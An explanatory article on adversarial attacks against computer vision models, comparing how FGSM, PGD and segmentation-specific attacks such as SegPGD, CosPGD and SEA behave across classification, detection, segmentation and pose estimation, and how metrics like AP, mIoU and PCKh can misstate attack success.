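# How the vision task changes which adversarial attacks succeed

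## Four vision tasks and the attacks they share

An adversarial attack on a vision model is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the model give a wrong answer. The change is often too slight for a person to notice. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes such attacks as evasion attacks, which target a model after training, whereas poisoning attacks corrupt the training itself. Most research has dealt with image classification, in which a neural network gives one label to a whole image. Systems for driving or medical imaging often have to locate things in the image as well. According to *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a large benchmark of such systems, findings on classifiers may not apply to them because the architectures and training losses differ.

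A photograph of a street, 1,000 pixels wide and 800 high, shows two pedestrians walking towards the camera, a cyclist riding away, a car at the kerb and a traffic light over the crossing. A classifier returns one label for the whole image, perhaps "street", with a confidence score.

A face detector returns two boxes, one around each pedestrian's face, and nothing for the cyclist, whose face is out of view. Many face detectors also return landmarks, such as the position of the eyes. Deng, Guo and Zhou trained the detector in *RetinaFace* (2019) with five landmarks per face. Face recognition, the separate task of working out whose face it is, uses landmarks to bring each face into a standard position, as *Face Detection with Feature Pyramids and Landmarks* (2019) explains. An error in detection can therefore spoil recognition too.

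An object detector returns six labelled boxes for the same photograph: three people, a bicycle, a car and a traffic light. Semantic segmentation gives each of the 800,000 pixels a class from a fixed list. *Mask R-CNN* (He, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2017) defines this task as classifying pixels without separating individual objects, so where the two pedestrians overlap, their pixels form a single region of "person". A pose estimator returns coordinates for the joints of each body. The network in *Target-Specific Action Classification for Automated Assessment of Human Motor Behavior from Video* (2019) outputs seventeen such points per person, or 51 for the three people here.

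### Backbone, head and post-processing

The networks that produce these different answers have much in common. He et al. divide a network into a backbone, which extracts features from the entire image, and a head, which turns those features into an answer. Features are maps of numbers that record what the network has detected at each location. Early layers detect edges and textures, and later layers detect larger parts of objects.

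Mask R-CNN shows that one backbone can support detection, segmentation and pose estimation. Its first stage proposes regions that might contain an object. For each region, the head then outputs a class, a correction to the box and a mask marking which pixels belong to the object. To estimate poses, He and colleagues kept this design but trained it to predict a mask for each joint, with a single pixel marked as correct. Several pose systems are similar. The one in *Multi-scale Aggregation R-CNN for 2D Multi-person Pose Estimation* (2019) has a single backbone and two small heads. One head decides whether a region contains a human, and the other produces a heatmap for each joint, which gives the likelihood that the joint is at each location. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards High Performance One-Stage Human Pose Estimation* that using the same features for person detection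 and pose estimation is more efficient.

"Sharing a backbone" can mean two things, though. In the systems just described, several heads use the same features at the same time. In other cases, two separate networks have the same backbone design, or started from the same weights and diverged during training. The pose network in *Target-Specific Action Classification*, for instance, started with weights from ImageNet, an image classification dataset, and then went through two rounds of training on human poses. Anyone reasoning from one task to another needs to know which kind of sharing is present, because a perturbation that corrupts shared features could affect every task that uses them.

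Post-processing comes after the head and turns raw scores into the final answer. A classifier picks the label with the highest score. A segmentation model does the same at every pixel, usually after enlarging a coarse map of scores to the size of the image. A pose estimator takes the peak of each heatmap. Detectors produce many overlapping candidates for one object, so a procedure called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it heavily. One configuration of Mask R-CNN starts from 1,000 proposals, runs non-maximum suppression, computes masks for the 100 best boxes that remain, and binarizes each mask at a threshold of 0.5. Tasks usually share the backbone, but the head and the post-processing are specific to each task.

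### An attack from the ground up

Training a network requires a loss, a number that is large when the output is far from the correct answer. The loss L(θ, x, y) depends on the network's weights θ, the image x and the correct answer y. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of images, whereas an attacker changes the image to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed.

The attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL, to work out how to change the image. The gradient contains one number for every colour value of every pixel. The number is positive if increasing that value slightly would raise the loss, and negative if decreasing it slightly would. The attacker computes the gradient by backpropagation, which training also uses to compute the gradient for the weights.

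The budget ε limits the change. Its commonest form is the L∞ norm, which Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, describe as the largest difference between corresponding pixels of the two images: every pixel may move, but none by more than ε. Most digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a usual budget is 8 of these steps. Papers that rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1 write the same budget as 8/255. With δ for the perturbation, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attacker's problem in one line:

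$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the cheapest attempt at this problem. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every value with a non-zero gradient changes by the full ε. If the loss were linear in the image, no perturbation limited to ε per value could increase it more. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a variant that adds the raw gradient instead, which doesn't limit the change to each pixel and can leave larger local differences.

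Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect of such small changes to the number of pixels. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. Moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. The street photograph has 2.4 million colour values, so if every weight has size 0.0001 and ε is 8, the score rises by 1,920. Random noise that moves each value up or down by 8 mostly cancels out and typically shifts the score by little more than 1. The hypothesis is that deep networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them over short distances for small shifts to add up in the same way.

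Over longer distances the approximation wears thin, because the gradient changes as the image does. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right)$$

Π is the projection, which moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget, and any value below 0 or above 255 back into range. The table shows both attacks on four pixel values, with invented gradients, a budget of 8 and PGD steps of 2.

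| Pixel | Clean value | Gradient | After FGSM | After PGD step 1 | New gradient | After PGD step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0.03 | 128 | 122 | 0.01 | 124 |
| B | 64 | −0.002 | 56 | 62 | 0.004 | 64 |
| C | 200 | 0.0001 | 208 | 202 | −0.02 | 200 |
| D | 254 | 0.5 | 255 | 255 | 0.4 | 255 |

Under FGSM, pixel C moves as far as pixel A although its gradient is 300 times smaller. Pixel D would reach 262 but is clipped to 255. After one small step, the gradients of pixels B and C change sign, so PGD reverses their direction, while FGSM has already moved them the full distance. If pixel A keeps rising, it reaches 128 at the fourth step, and the projection holds it there from then on.

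The basic iterative method (BIM, or IGSM) is nearly the same attack as PGD. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) treats the two as equivalent under an L∞ budget. BIM starts from the clean image, while PGD often starts from a random point within the budget, and careful testers run it from several. The number of steps also varies. The original rule for BIM gives ten steps of size 1 at a budget of 8, whereas *SemSegBench & DetecBench* uses 20 steps.

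Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will find a much higher loss than PGD does. That conjecture is much of the reason PGD is the default test, but the experiments supporting it used classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. The conjecture also concerns the loss the attacker has chosen to raise, and that choice is nearly automatic for a classifier but not for the other tasks.

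### Kinds of attack

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker doesn't have the model's weights or gradients, but definitions differ on what the attacker does have. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) assume the attacker can observe the model's outputs. Akhtar and Mian require only that the attacker create the perturbation without knowing the model's parameters, which also covers someone who computes it on a different network and hopes it will also fool the target model. Because these capabilities are quite different, claims of black-box robustness should specify which one the attacker had in the test.

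An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted attack seeks one in particular. The formulas above are untargeted. For the targeted version the attacker puts the desired answer t in place of y and lowers the loss instead of raising it, which turns the plus sign into a minus, as in the form that *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives for FGSM:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t))$$

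FGSM and PGD compute a separate perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works when added to many images, so the attacker can compute it once, before seeing the images they will attack.

In a patch attack, the attacker changes only a confined region of the image and doesn't try to hide the change. The region can have any contents, and the attacker can often print the patch and place it in the scene. Machado and colleagues note that attacks on physical objects usually target object detection rather than classification.

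### What changes with the task

Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation to the street photograph, within a budget of 8, and passes the result to all four systems. The number of answers that have to go wrong differs between them. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) counts in "targets", the separate things a network classifies. A classifier has one target, the whole image, while a segmentation model has one per pixel, here 800,000. A detector's targets are candidate boxes. The number of possible boxes grows with the square of the pixel count, and about 160 billion fit into this photograph, though a detector examines only a few hundred or a few thousand. Xie and colleagues infer that detection is harder to attack than segmentation. That holds if the attacker wants every answer to be wrong. An attacker who only wants one pedestrian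 to disappear has far fewer boxes to deal with, and a single face or wrist is a smaller goal still.

An attack with many possible targets also has many possible losses. In classification, the attacker normally raises the same loss that trained the network. Segmentation has a loss at every pixel, and the attacker must decide how to combine them. If the attack adds them all up, pixels that are already wrong can keep affecting the gradient, so Xie and colleagues drop each target from the sum once the network gets it wrong. Mask R-CNN trains on the sum of three terms, for class, box and mask. Raising the class term tends to produce wrong labels, while raising the box term tends to move the boxes out of place and may leave every label unchanged. The pose version of Mask R-CNN has another loss, which treats locating each joint as a choice among the 3,136 cells of a 56 by 56 grid. FGSM and PGD work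 with any of these losses, and each loss yields a different perturbation.

A higher loss does not guarantee a wrong final answer, because post-processing determines which of the network's outputs are kept. In a classifier, there is little room for a discrepancy between the two. In a detector, an attack may lower the score of the best box around a pedestrian, only for non-maximum suppression to keep the second-best box, which it would otherwise have deleted. The candidate boxes can also change when the image does. Xie and colleagues found that when a perturbation targets the original proposals, the network may still classify a new set correctly.

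Finally, each task has its own measure of damage. Classification uses the share of wrong labels, segmentation uses the overlap between predicted and true regions (mIoU), object detection uses precision averaged over recall levels and classes (mAP), and pose estimation uses the share of predicted joints close enough to their true positions (PCKh). There is no fixed way to convert a ten-point drop on one measure into a drop on another.

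## Deciding what counts as a successful attack on each task

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label is wrong. The outputs of other vision tasks can be wrong in several ways, and an attack may cause only one kind of error. Whether that counts as a success depends on what the attacker wanted and which score the tester uses, so two testers can report opposite results for the same attacked images.

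### Goals for each task

*Overload* (2023) lists four goals for attacks on object detectors: making objects appear, hiding them, changing their class and shifting their boxes. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds the goal of slowing the detector down. The attacker creates so many false boxes that non-maximum suppression takes too long for a system that has to react in real time.

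Attacks on segmentation can change the whole output or only part of it. *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht et al.) distinguishes three goals for a targeted attack. A static target is one fixed output for every image, such as an empty street. A dynamic target removes one class, such as pedestrians, and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. A confusing target changes the position or size of a class, for instance by shrinking pedestrians so that they seem further away than they are.

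For pose estimation, Ronchi and Perona (2017) give a useful list of ordinary mistakes in *Benchmarking and Error Diagnosis in Multi-Instance Pose Estimation*. They sort misplaced joints into four groups. "Jitter" is a small error around the right place. In an "inversion", the estimator puts the left wrist where the right one is, and in a "swap" it puts the wrist on someone else's body. A "miss" is a joint that isn't placed near any real joint. Estimators can also overlook a whole person or detect one who isn't there.

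| Goal | Classifier | Segmentation | Object detector | Face detector | Pose estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel | Wrong label for the image | Region takes another class | Box stays, class changes | Not possible | Left and right joints trade places |
| Hide | Not possible | Region merges into its surroundings | Box disappears | Box disappears | Person goes missing |
| Invent | Not possible | Region appears | Box appears on empty road | Box appears on a wall | Skeleton appears where nobody stands |
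| Move or resize | Not possible | Region shifts or shrinks | Box shifts or shrinks | Box or landmarks shift | Joint shifts |

A face detector only classifies regions as face or not face, so an attacker who wants one person to pass for another has to attack face recognition instead. A classifier always returns a label, so it can't miss an object the way a detector can. The same is true of a pose estimator given a cropped image of one person, because every heatmap has a peak. In systems that detect people first, such as the pose version of Mask R-CNN, attacking the detection stage may be the easiest way to hide someone.

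An untargeted attack doesn't control which kind of error the model makes. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran one such attack against one detector on four example images. On three, the detector returned false objects and none of the real ones. On the fourth, a picture of two cats, it returned nothing. The success rate of an untargeted attack, even a high one, therefore doesn't measure how easily an attacker could hide a pedestrian.

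### Scores for segmentation

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that receive the right class. Suppose a 2,048 by 1,024 pixel street photograph shows a single pedestrian, who covers 2,000 pixels, and an attack makes the model label all of them as road. The photograph has about 2.1 million pixels, so pixel accuracy falls by about 0.1 percentage points. Human annotators disagree with each other by much more than that. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) reports that when annotators labelled 30 images twice, the two versions agreed on 98% of pixels, excluding any that either annotator had marked as unclear.

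Intersection over union (IoU) looks at one class at a time:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

For the class "person", TP is the number of person pixels that the model labels correctly, FP is the number of other pixels that it labels as person, and FN is the number of person pixels that it misses. With the pedestrian erased, TP is 0 and FN is 2,000, so the score for the class falls to 0. The mIoU is the average score over all classes. Cityscapes evaluates 19 classes, so one class falling to 0 lowers the mIoU by up to about 5 points.

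That result depends on there being only one pedestrian. Cityscapes adds up TP, FP and FN over the whole test set before dividing. Its images show seven people on average, so 500 images would show about 3,500. If all these people were the same size and the model had labelled them perfectly, erasing one would lower the person class's score by 0.03 points. A tester who cares about single pedestrians needs to compute the score for each image or count the pedestrians who disappear.

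IoU also gives large objects more weight. A nearby pedestrian who covers 40,000 pixels counts for as much as twenty distant ones of 2,000 pixels each. The Cityscapes benchmark therefore adds another score, iIoU, which weights the pixels of each object so that small and large ones count equally. To compare the two scores, the dataset's creators took the correct labels, reduced their resolution by a factor of 32 and enlarged them again, which wipes out small objects. IoU was still 75.4%, but iIoU was only 53.7%. Part of the gap arises because iIoU leaves out classes without separate objects, such as road and sky, whose large areas change little when the labels are shrunk and enlarged.

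Neither score shows what the model predicted in place of the pedestrian. The person class loses the same amount whether the model predicts road or a bicycle there, though a car would brake only for the bicycle.

### Scores for detection

A detection counts as a true positive if it has the right class and its box overlaps a real object's box with an IoU of at least a set value, often 0.5. Precision, TP/(TP + FP), is the share of detections that are right. Recall, TP/(TP + FN), is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Both depend on the score threshold, because a deployed detector discards every box that scores below it.

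Average precision (AP) covers all score thresholds. It is computed by ranking the detections of one class by score and averaging the precision at successive levels of recall. Chow and colleagues define mAP as the mean of AP over classes. Nguyen and colleagues use the same name for an average over several IoU thresholds, so a reported mAP is hard to interpret without its definition.

In this invented example, a detector finds five pedestrians and raises one false alarm. One attack lowers only pedestrian C's score, from 0.62 to 0.45. Another lowers all the scores by the same proportion.

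| Detection | Clean score | Attack on C only | Attack on all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian A | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Pedestrian B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Pedestrian C | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Pedestrian D | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Pedestrian E | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| False alarm | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| **Recall at a threshold of 0.5** | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| **AP** | 100% | 100% | 100% |

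A system with a threshold of 0.5 loses one pedestrian in the first attack and three in the second, but AP stays at 100% in both. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) point out in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* that AP depends only on the order of the scores. If the false alarm had scored 0.50, the attack on C would have moved C below it and lowered AP to 96.7%. In a test set with thousands of pedestrians, one pedestrian's effect on AP would be too small to notice.

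Different errors can also produce the same AP. Oksuz and colleagues construct one detector that finds half the objects with no false alarms, and another that finds all of them but adds a near-duplicate of each. Both have an AP of 0.5. An attack that hides half the objects would therefore get the same score as one that causes a near-duplicate detection of every object.

Some false objects don't lower AP. *Beyond mAP* (2022) gives an example with ten real objects and ten detections, one of which is a false alarm. AP is 0.81 if the false alarm has the highest score and 0.9 if it has the lowest, the same as without it. Small shifts of a box may not lower AP either, since a true positive earns no extra credit for a tighter fit, as *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) notes. A box 60 pixels wide can slide 15 pixels sideways and still have an IoU of 0.6 with its old position. At an IoU threshold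 of 0.5, an attack that moves every well-placed box this far would appear to have failed.

When mAP does collapse, it gives no hint of which goal the attacker reached. Chow and colleagues tested attacks that hide objects, invent them or relabel them, and on one detector every attack drove the AP of every class almost to zero. They therefore define a separate success rate for each goal:

- For hiding, the rate is the share of objects detected in the clean image that no box covers after the attack. A box with the wrong class still counts as cover, so relabelling an object doesn't count as hiding it.
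- For inventing, it is the share of images in which the detector returns more boxes than before. An attack that hides two real objects and invents two false ones scores nothing.
- For relabelling, it is the share of detected objects that keep roughly the same box but receive the class the attacker chose.

These rates use the detector's output on the clean image as the baseline, whereas AP uses the true objects. The clean output makes sense as a baseline for hiding attacks, because an attacker can't hide a pedestrian the detector had already missed. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) still counts removed, relabelled and added detections separately. It uses only images with exactly one detection, which makes the counting easy but leaves out crowded scenes.

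### Scores for pose

PCKh counts a joint as correct if its distance from the true position is less than a fraction α of the size of the head:

$$\mathrm{PCKh}^{\alpha} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(\|y_i - \hat{y}_i\| < \alpha h\right)$$

N is the number of joints, yᵢ the true position of joint i, ŷᵢ the predicted one and h the size of the head. The symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The usual α is 0.5, a lenient limit compared with those of other tasks. For a person whose head measures 30 pixels, the limit is 15 pixels. If an attack moves the predicted wrist 12 pixels from its true position, the wrist still counts as correct. If the attack moves it 18 pixels, the wrist counts as wrong, the same as if it had moved 300.

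PCKh measures the distance from the joint's true position, not from the clean prediction. If the estimator was already 10 pixels off, another 6 in the same direction are enough to make the joint count as an error. An attack can therefore do well on this metric by moving joints that were already almost wrong.

*On the Calibration of Human Pose Estimation* (2023) calls object keypoint similarity (OKS) the most comprehensive of the common measures, because it allows for the size of the person and for differences between joints. It gives each joint a grade between 0 and 1 and averages the grades over the joints that annotators have labelled:

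$$\mathrm{OKS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2s^2k_i^2}\right)$$

Here, dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and true positions, and s is the scale of the person, the square root of the area they cover in pixels. The constant kᵢ depends on the type of joint and, according to Ronchi and Perona, reflects how consistently people mark that joint, based on 5,000 images that several people annotated. *Automatic infant 2D pose estimation from videos* (2024) explains that the constants are strictest for the eyes and nose and most lenient for the hips.

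For a person with s = 100 and an illustrative k of 0.12 for the wrist, an error of 12 pixels gets a grade of 0.61 and an error of 18 pixels gets 0.32, whereas PCKh counts the first as correct and the second as incorrect. With a k of 0.05, as for an eye, the same 12 pixels would get only 0.06.

A grade for each joint shows more than PCKh does, but benchmarks rarely report it. They usually count a person as correctly detected if OKS passes a threshold, compute AP, and average the result over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, as Lan, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Vision-based Human Pose Estimation via Deep Learning*. Suppose 16 of a person's 17 joints are perfect and an attack moves the predicted position of the last one, a wrist, to the far side of the image. OKS is then 16/17, or 0.94, so the person still counts as correctly detected at nine of the ten thresholds. The benchmark score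 barely changes, even though an attacker who wanted to change what the hand seems to be doing has succeeded.

### When the score has no gradient

FGSM and PGD need a useful gradient, and most of these scores don't provide one. If the error in a predicted wrist position grows from 12 to 14 pixels, PCKh doesn't change, but at 15 pixels it drops abruptly. Its gradient is therefore zero wherever it exists. IoU and AP have the same problem because they are also computed from counts. OKS varies smoothly with the predicted coordinates, but those coordinates come from the peak of a heatmap, which jumps from one cell to the next.

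The attacker therefore raises a loss that has a gradient, usually the training loss, and hopes that the score will fall. It often does, but the loss can also rise without lowering the score. Many pose networks train on the squared error between the predicted heatmap and the correct one, and an attack can increase that error by adding faint values all over the map without moving the peak. In segmentation, the 2,000-pixel pedestrian contributes about 0.1% of the terms in a loss summed over pixels, while the person class makes up a nineteenth of mIoU. An attack on the summed loss may therefore use most of its budget on road and sky.

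Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, tried to close this gap by building the score into the loss. They point out that for classification there is a well-established link between the usual training losses and accuracy, but no such guarantee for the losses common in pose estimation or segmentation. Their replacement is a product of two factors:

$$L_{\text{Houdini}} = P(\gamma > \Delta)\cdot \ell(\hat{y}, y)$$

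The second factor, ℓ(ŷ, y), measures the damage using the task's own score, such as the share of misplaced joints or 1 minus the IoU. It compares the complete outputs ŷ (predicted) and y (true). Testers can use any numerical measure they care about, because it doesn't have to be differentiable.

The first factor supplies the gradient. The network gives every possible output a score, and Δ is the true output's score minus the predicted output's score. The factor is the probability that a random draw γ from a standard normal distribution exceeds Δ. This probability is 0.02 when Δ is 2, 0.5 when the two scores are equal, and 0.98 when Δ is −2, meaning the wrong output scores higher by 2. The product is never larger than the real damage, and it approaches the real damage as the network becomes more confident in the wrong output.

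Raising this loss pushes the score of the wrong output up and that of the true output down, both with a strength of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-\Delta^2/2}\;\ell(\hat{y},y)$$

The attack is pushed harder towards errors that do more damage to the score. The exponential makes this push strongest when the two outputs are nearly level. At a lead of 5, the push shrinks to about four millionths of its maximum, so it does little to guide the attack when the network is very sure of the right answer.

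Another obstacle is that the network's prediction is still correct at the start of the attack, so the damage and its gradient are both zero. The attacker therefore has to choose a wrong output to aim for. For pose, Cisse and colleagues chose the highest-scoring position at least half a head away from the joint, which is the easiest error that PCKh will count.

The experiments used 3,000 validation images from the MPII dataset for pose estimation and the Cityscapes validation images for segmentation, with one network for each task. The table gives the perturbation size that each loss needed, measured as the root mean square change per pixel. Runs ended when they converged or after 300 steps.

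| Attack | Point of comparison | Training loss | Houdini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose, untargeted | PCKh at 50% | 0.0048 | 0.0037 |
| Pose, untargeted | End of run | 0.0093 | 0.0048 |
| Pose, targeted | PCKh at 50% | 0.0050 | 0.0049 |
| Pose, targeted | End of run | 0.0089 | 0.0079 |
| Segmentation, untargeted | mIoU halved | 0.0037 | 0.0026 |
| Segmentation, untargeted | End of run | 0.0117 | 0.0095 |
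| Segmentation, targeted | mIoU halved | 0.0074 | 0.0054 |
| Segmentation, targeted | End of run | 0.0389 | 0.0392 |

Houdini's clearest advantage over the training loss is in untargeted pose attacks, where it reduced PCKh to zero in about 100 steps, while the training loss had not done so after 300. In segmentation, Houdini halved mIoU with a perturbation about 30% smaller. Its advantage is slight for targeted pose attacks and disappears by the end of the run for targeted segmentation attacks, although the paper claims better results in all cases.

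Cisse and colleagues remark that the poses predicted for the attacked images still looked plausible overall, with mistakes typical of pose estimators, even though PCKh was zero. An attack guided by a score does not need to do more damage than the score measures. With PCKh, that can mean placing joints just over half a head length from their true positions.

Houdini is now mainly of historical interest. Its experiments used networks from 2016 or earlier. They measured how small a perturbation could be for a given amount of damage, so the results aren't directly comparable with those at a fixed budget such as ε = 8. Later attacks on segmentation use losses designed for that task.

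### What to record before testing

A tester should decide on the goal, the score, the thresholds and how to report damage before running any attack. Once the results are in, it is too easy to pick the number that suits the conclusion. The result in the pedestrian example above could be reported equally well as "AP unchanged" or "60% of pedestrians lost".

The goal should include a rule for when an image counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues mention one hiding attack whose creators count an image only if every box in it disappears. If an attack hides two of the three pedestrians in every image, its success rate is 0% under that rule, 67% if the tester counts each hidden pedestrian as a success, and 100% if one missing pedestrian per image is enough.

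The metric should measure whether the attack achieved its goal: recall for hiding objects, the number of false boxes for inventing them, and the wrist joint's error for displacing a wrist. Reporting mAP, mIoU or PCKh as well allows comparison with other work. Thresholds should come from the system in use, if there is one. Oksuz and colleagues found that the best score threshold varies considerably between classes and between detectors, so choosing 0.5 for everything affects the result. If the operating threshold is unknown, recall at several thresholds is more informative than recall at one.

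An attack's damage can be measured as an absolute drop, the clean score minus the attacked score, or as a relative drop, which divides that difference by the clean score. The choice can change how two models rank. Chow and colleagues computed perturbations on one detector and applied them to two versions of another, YOLOv3. The mAP of the larger version fell from 83.43% to 56.21%, and that of the smaller from 71.84% to 46.00%. The larger version lost more points (27.2 against 25.8), but the smaller lost a larger share of its clean score (36% against 33%). Reporting both the clean and attacked scores lets readers calculate either measure. It also avoids confusion over terms, since Nguyen and colleagues use "relative robustness" for the difference between two models' attacked scores.

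For a car's pedestrian detector, the record might specify that the attack aims to hide pedestrians and that recall is measured over all pedestrians in the test images. It might also set the score and overlap thresholds to 0.5, matching the car's own settings, and give the relative damage alongside both recall figures.

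## Testing a semantic segmentation model

An untargeted attack on a segmentation model has to make the model mislabel hundreds of thousands of pixels with a single perturbation. PGD on the training loss often leaves many of them correctly labeled. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) points out that the loss can keep rising merely because it grows on pixels that are already misclassified. The attack then wastes its budget on those pixels, and the model looks more robust than it is.

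### Why plain PGD stalls

For each pixel, the network outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class. Its derivative with respect to the true class's logit u_y is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial u_y} = -(1-p_y)$$

The size of this derivative, 1 − p_y, determines how strongly the pixel influences the attack. It is close to 0 for a pixel that the network confidently labels correctly and close to 1 for one that it confidently mislabels.

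Partway through an attack on a 100-pixel image, suppose the network gets 60 pixels wrong, giving their true class a probability of 0.05, and gets the other 40 right with a probability of 0.95. Each pixel's pull is one minus the probability of its true class, so the wrong pixels have a total pull of 60 × 0.95 = 57 and the right ones have 40 × 0.05 = 2. About 97% of the pull therefore comes from pixels that the attacker no longer needs to change.

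These figures describe the gradient at the network's output. Backpropagation carries this gradient to the image, adding up the contributions of all output pixels for each colour value, and PGD keeps only the sign of each sum. When correctly classified and misclassified pixels contribute opposite signs, the misclassified pixels usually determine the result. An image classifier doesn't have this conflict because each sum has only one term, and the size of that term doesn't affect its sign.

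In an example from *CosPGD*, Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) ran 40 steps of PGD against DeepLabV3, a widely used segmentation network. The network then labelled most of the image as a class that was present in one part of it, and that part kept its correct label.

### Changing the weight of each pixel

One remedy is to ignore the wrong pixels, as Xie and colleagues do. Gu and colleagues found that this works poorly, because ignored pixels can become right again a few steps later. Their attack, SegPGD, gives wrong pixels a weight λ that grows from zero:

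$$L_t = \frac{1-\lambda_t}{N}\sum_{i\in R} L_i + \frac{\lambda_t}{N}\sum_{i\in W} L_i, \qquad \lambda_t=\frac{t-1}{2T}$$

R is the set of pixels the model classifies correctly, W is the set it misclassifies, N is the number of pixels, and L_i is the cross-entropy of pixel i. The attack runs for T steps, and t is the current step. At step 1, only the pixels in R count. By the last step, both sets have nearly equal weight, which helps prevent pixels in W from becoming correctly classified again.

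The correction fades quickly, though. In a 100-step attack, if the probabilities in the example stay the same, the wrong pixels provide more than half of the pull from step 8 and 90% of it by step 51.

CosPGD uses a continuous weight instead of a division into right and wrong. The weight is the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities p and the correct answer, which is a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class:

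$$w = \frac{p_y}{\lVert p\rVert_2}$$

CosPGD multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by a weight w. With two classes, w is almost 1 for the correctly classified pixels in the example and about 0.05 for the misclassified ones. If w is treated as a constant within each step, the misclassified pixels' share of the gradient falls from 97% to 60%, without any schedule. The weight also changes smoothly, whereas SegPGD's jumps whenever a label flips. Agnihotri and colleagues found that the gradient changed direction less often between steps under CosPGD than under PGD or SegPGD.

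Agnihotri and colleagues attacked DeepLabV3 on the PASCAL VOC dataset (20 object classes plus background) with a budget of 8 and 100 steps. They measured an mIoU of 6.79% under PGD, 2.69% under SegPGD and almost 0% under CosPGD. Gu and colleagues, however, measured 2.85% under 100 steps of PGD on the same architecture and dataset. The two PGD results differ by about as much as the PGD and SegPGD results in the first set of tests. A difference between two attacks is therefore meaningful only if the same group ran both on the same trained model.

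These models were undefended, and every attack nearly destroys such models given enough steps. The choice of attack matters more when there are few steps. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked SegFormer, a transformer network, on ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes. With a budget of 8 and three steps, PGD reduced mIoU to 3.4%, SegPGD to 2.3% and CosPGD to 1.0%. On defended models, the attacks still differ in strength even after hundreds of steps.

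### Combining several losses

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) argue in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* that no single loss is enough to test a segmentation model. Their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) attacks each image with three losses and keeps the most damaging results.

The masked cross-entropy loss completely ignores pixels that are already misclassified. Gu and colleagues had advised against this, but it was the best single attack on pixel accuracy in 11 of 18 settings, and its lead was widest at large budgets. Croce and colleagues conjecture that a large budget pushes wrong pixels so far from the correct label that they rarely return to it. With a small budget, many pixels stay close to the point where the label flips, so ignoring the wrong ones is riskier.

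For those cases SEA includes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Unlike cross-entropy it has an upper limit, and a pixel's pull under this loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p_y(1-p_y)\,\log\frac{1+p_y}{p_y}$$

This pull shrinks to zero as p_y does. In the 100-pixel example, this shrinking helps only a little, because the wrong pixels still provide 86% of the pull when their p_y is 0.05. If their p_y falls to 0.001, their share drops to 23%, while under cross-entropy it would stay at 97%.

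SEA's remaining loss targets mIoU. The mIoU pools the counts from all test images, so an attack on one image can't optimize it directly. Croce and colleagues get round this with an upper bound. Removing the false positives from the denominator of a class's IoU can only raise the result:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}\;\le\;\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

The right-hand side is the share of the class's pixels that the network labels correctly. To lower the average of this share over classes, the attack divides each pixel's masked cross-entropy by the number of training-set pixels in that pixel's class. If road has 200 times as many pixels as people do, each person pixel is weighted 200 times as heavily as a road pixel. This balanced loss gave the lowest mIoU of any single attack in 15 of the 18 settings.

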